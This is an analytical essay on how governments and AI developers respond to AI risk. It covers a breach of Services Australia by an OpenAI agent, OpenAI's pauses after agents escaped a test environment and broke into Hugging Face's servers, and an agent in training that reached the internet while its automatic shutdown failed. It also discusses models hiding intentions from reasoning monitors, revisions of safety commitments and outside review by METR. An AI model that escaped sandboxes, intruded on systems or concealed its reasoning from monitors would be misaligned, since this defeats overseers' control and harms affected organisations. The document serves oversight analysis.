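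OpenAI accounted for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the incident, in a review covering billions of agent runs, and another 29 to report it. Services Australia and the rest of the government took the last nine. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours in a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day. Confirming the weakness then took about four days, including a weekend, and the news took up to four more to reach the prime minister's office. Routing the inbox to the agency's security centre, which works around the clock, would have cost little but saved only about a day and a half of the 92 days.

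The more serious failure is that Services Australia apparently didn't notice the break-in for 83 days and learned of it only because the intruder's owner emailed the agency, which a criminal group would not have done. The weakness let anyone run instructions on the server through a public web page without a password, so the agency needed to find it by testing its own site or spotting odd activity in its records. Both are ordinary security work and require no special knowledge of AI.

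Experts elsewhere in the government didn't help because nobody had told them. Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the bodies that learned of the breach nine days after the email. An agency's contacts can matter as much as its own specialists. A rule to inform the institute as soon as a report mentions an AI agent would have brought it in on 11 September. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

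The case can't show how common such failures are. Other agencies may have caught similar intrusions early and never mentioned them, or may still not know about them.

### Is public caution a defect?

Many people who study government see caution as the main problem. The Mercatus Center's *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?* urges a strategy of "broad, rapid diffusion" in place of "rules-for-rules' sake". Brookings describes a risk-averse, hierarchical culture in which even talented technologists may choose conventional methods if they doubt their leaders will support them. Delay also harms people. If AI could shorten a queue for disability payments, each month of hesitation leaves people without money.

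One argument for caution is that a wrong decision can harm someone who has no other agency to turn to. The Federation of American Scientists argues that people will accept AI in areas such as public benefits only if they trust the government to use it safely. Agencies also have a practical reason to wait, because committing early could leave them with a product that is soon overtaken. A senior official at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, compared today's AI market with the search engines of the early 2000s, when Google overtook AltaVista.

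A hypothetical benefits office shows where the two sides disagree. It handles 400,000 claims a year. An AI system would save it £3 million in staff costs and shorten the wait by six weeks, but would wrongly refuse an extra 1% of claims. If each of those 4,000 people loses £1,000, the harm is £4 million, more than the office saves. But if every claimant values the shorter wait at £20, that adds £8 million in benefits, and the system is worth having as long as it wrongly refuses less than an extra 2.75% of claims.

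Neither the £4 million nor the £8 million appears in the office's accounts. A manager who looks only at the budget would adopt the system whatever its error rate. One who fears a scandal would reject it at almost any error rate, because a wrongful refusal makes the news more easily than a long queue. The law may also forbid the tradeoff, because the people who gain from faster decisions are not the ones who lose their payments. No one can judge whether an agency's caution is a defect or a safeguard until the agency knows its error rate, and the gaps in the federal inventories suggest that many agencies either don't know it or haven't recorded it.

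Some agencies have pushed ahead with AI without the staff to oversee or support it. The Pentagon sped up its adoption of AI while most of its oversight posts were empty. The IRS kept planning new uses after losing the staff to support them. *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the British government expects £45 billion a year in savings from digital change and AI, and that the NAO has warned it needs better workforce planning to secure them. Announcing the savings before the staff are in place is similar to companies cutting jobs because of what AI might soon do.

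Auditors can't fully settle the argument while agencies keep so few records of their choices, and sometimes auditors can't see the records that exist. When GAO examined how six agencies had protected data from DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, some agencies withheld documents and two disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). That audit wasn't about AI, but an audit of AI would depend on the same cooperation.

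GAO studied AI purchases at four agencies and found that none was systematically collecting lessons from them. One purchase was a VA system, retired in January 2023, that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. Retiring it was either a sound decision or the loss of something valuable, depending on the reason. All four agencies have agreed to start recording such lessons, which would let auditors check a few years later whether the cautious agencies had been right.

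## AI developers: advance commitments, pauses and outside review

AI developers usually see a capability shift first because they test models before selling them. Anthropic could hold back Mythos Preview only because it knew what the model could do before anyone else did. But early knowledge helps only if the company acts on it, which may mean stopping work that its investors are paying for. Outsiders want to know beforehand which developers would act on what they learn.

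### Organizations that rarely fail

Some organizations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American air traffic control, a power company and the Navy's aircraft carriers. On the carriers, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt landings on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe built on this research in high-reliability theory, best known from their 2001 book *Managing the Unexpected*. They describe five habits:

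- Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a small fault as a sign that something larger may be wrong.
- Reluctance to simplify. They look for more than one explanation and distrust the convenient one.
- Sensitivity to operations, meaning that managers know what is happening at the front line today as well as what the plan says.
- Commitment to resilience. The organization expects errors and practises containing them.
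- Deference to expertise. In an emergency the decision goes to whoever knows most, whatever their rank.

A foam strike led to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and because they landed safely, NASA managers came to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it dismissed a model's minor escape from a test environment because it caused no harm.

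The main criticism is that the theory starts from organizations with good records and looks for what they share. Others with the same habits may have had accidents that nobody studied. A good record can also be partly luck. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documents a long series of near-disasters in the history of American nuclear weapons, despite a record free of accidental nuclear explosions. Charles Perrow had argued in 1984 that some accidents will happen, however careful the staff are, in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other.

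Research on hospitals is more useful for prediction because it measured the habits before the outcomes. In 2007, Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed nurses in more than a hundred hospital units. Units that scored higher on these habits had fewer reported medication errors and patient falls over the next six months, though a unit that hid its errors would look good too. Comparisons between AI developers and hospitals or carriers are also limited, because a nurse knows what a normal shift looks like, while a developer's staff may be watching a model do something no model has done before.

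### Rules fixed before the danger arrives

Many AI developers have published advance commitments, which are rules for which findings will trigger which actions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, includes such rules for hacking. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists common features of these commitments, including conditions for halting development, set times for testing, and internal and external oversight.

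1. The framework sets a threshold. Its top level, Critical, covers a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
2. Staff test each new model against the threshold and try to draw out everything it can do.
3. If a model reaches Critical, a required safeguard applies. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls to match, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.
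4. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The main reason to set such a rule before a test is that nobody yet knows whose product the result will delay. Staff can discuss the acceptable level of danger fairly calmly then, which is harder once somebody has a launch date to defend. In terms of the earlier decision rule, before pressure makes the cost of acting look larger, the company commits to the probability at which it will act. Outsiders can also compare the commitment with what the company later does.

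Findings are rarely clear-cut. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. A company that waits for certainty will act late, but one that acts on every suspicion will stop often and come to resent the rule.

The more serious weakness is that a company can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast" (Semafor). Firstpost reported that the company also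 blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the automatic trigger with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic argues, coherently, that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the dangerous model gets built anyway and the careful developer has less influence over how. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment that lapses when rivals are ahead lapses when commercial pressure is strongest, which is when outsiders most need it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now trust no developer's safety commitments.

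Revision isn't a bad sign in itself, because people wrote these rules before they had seen the systems. Anthropic lists three more changes to its policy by 26 May, making eight versions in 32 months. OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. A forecaster would learn more from whether each revision made the trigger easier or harder to reach, and whether it came before or after tests showed a model approaching it. It also matters who else has to agree to a change. The EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have a safety policy, but they still write their own.

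### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let them resume one at a time after checks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a wider pause, and a second followed in September.

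| | Announced 18 August | 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra might reach Critical | An agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the newest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
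| Speed | The riskiest runs stopped right after the break-in; the announcement came 44 days after OpenAI's security response began on 5 July | Monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking 3 minutes later, and the run stopped after two and a half hours |
| What changed | Stricter isolation, and monitoring of all such training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at or above a set ability | Two independent layers of blocking, then a central way to stop any run |

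Most of the September times come from a Japanese article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI detected and disclosed the September problem much faster than it did the Medicare break-in in June. News outlets were covering its report within a week.

Stopping the run went less well. Under the August rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule seems to cover the September run, yet the run continued for about five times as long. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown had failed. So OpenAI had a rule, a timely alert and people looking at it, but no reliable way to carry out the decision. In its report, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its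 safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's new arrangements. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI now trains models without internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A system called Control Room stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into a program. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails. Use by staff is riskier in some ways, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.

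Part of the monitoring relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In August, Fortune (2026) noted that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the model's behavior, as researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have shown. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

Both pauses were short. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, a two-week delay forgoes about 9% growth in time horizons (2 to the power 14 ÷ 110 is 1.09) and an 11-day delay about 7%. The hold on the largest run probably set the company back further, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The pauses are therefore good evidence that the company can stop for two weeks, but weak evidence that it would accept a six-month pause while a rival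 caught up. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort was genuine, but expected that whether it lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

### Checks from outside

A developer that judges its own safety is like a tester who reports to the manager who chose the product. Outside reviewers can correct for this if they get enough access. In May, for example, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that looked at the danger from agents working inside the companies.

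In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Two days later, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents in July.

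The Anthropic review matters for forecasting because the low risk it found may depend on the models' limited capability, which isn't a trait of the company and will disappear as the models improve. METR also lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the public version left out, so anyone relying on the published report would have rated the company too highly.

Reviewers still depend on the company for access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four groups to work on site: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An outsider comparing developers could ask whether reviewers choose what to examine, whether they can publish an unfavourable result without permission, and what the company changed after the last such result.

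On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the standards require. The commitments are voluntary. Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and regulators can punish a bad auditor.

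### Staff who object

Deference to expertise requires that experts can disagree with their managers without losing their jobs. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

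Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or the three dismissed employees are right. A company may have good reasons to guard its secrets, but it could still use a breach of its rules as a pretext for dismissing someone. The effect on other employees may be the same either way. The three feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals was discouraging colleagues from speaking up, and outside assessors depend on employees who will talk to them.

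Others left by choice, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken" when he left. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

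The number of such departures would be a poor measure, because a developer where people argue openly may produce more public complaints than one where they keep quiet, and a company with 300 safety researchers will lose more of them than one with 20. It would be better to count how often an internal objection changed a decision. OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, so the company could make a small start by publishing how many proposals it accepts.

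### Inferring traits from six companies

Only a few companies build the most capable models, which limits what anyone can learn by comparing them. Suppose six developers face the same danger and three respond well. A trait that exactly three of them share would match the good responses perfectly by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six. A researcher who checked eight unrelated traits of this kind would have about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of finding at least one perfect match.

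OpenAI's September run is only one case, but it is enough to show that a written rule and the authority to stop do not guarantee a quick stop. An outsider should therefore ask when the developer last held a stop drill and how long the stop took, because one drill would give better evidence than governance charts.

It is harder to judge whether independent review predicts a good response. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face incident, so its outside review was partly a response to danger and can't also count as an earlier trait that predicted that response. METR did find problems that the public reports had not made clear. But there is no otherwise identical developer without outside reviewers to compare against, so nobody knows how many of those problems developers would have found and fixed by themselves.

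The companies' own statements are the most direct evidence of commercial pressure. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pause commitment. In December OpenAI called for shared rules, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. Its proposal did not specify where the first threshold should be or how to pass it. Blaming rivals is convenient for both companies, but it also concedes that their own commitments may not hold. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion from outside the companies. He told Axios that it would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" for people to stay in charge (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

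Every leading developer faces this pressure, so researchers have no unpressured company for comparison. They could instead follow one company as the pressure changes. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and researchers could record its stopping rules, safety staffing and reviewers' access now, then check which are still in place a year after the sale.
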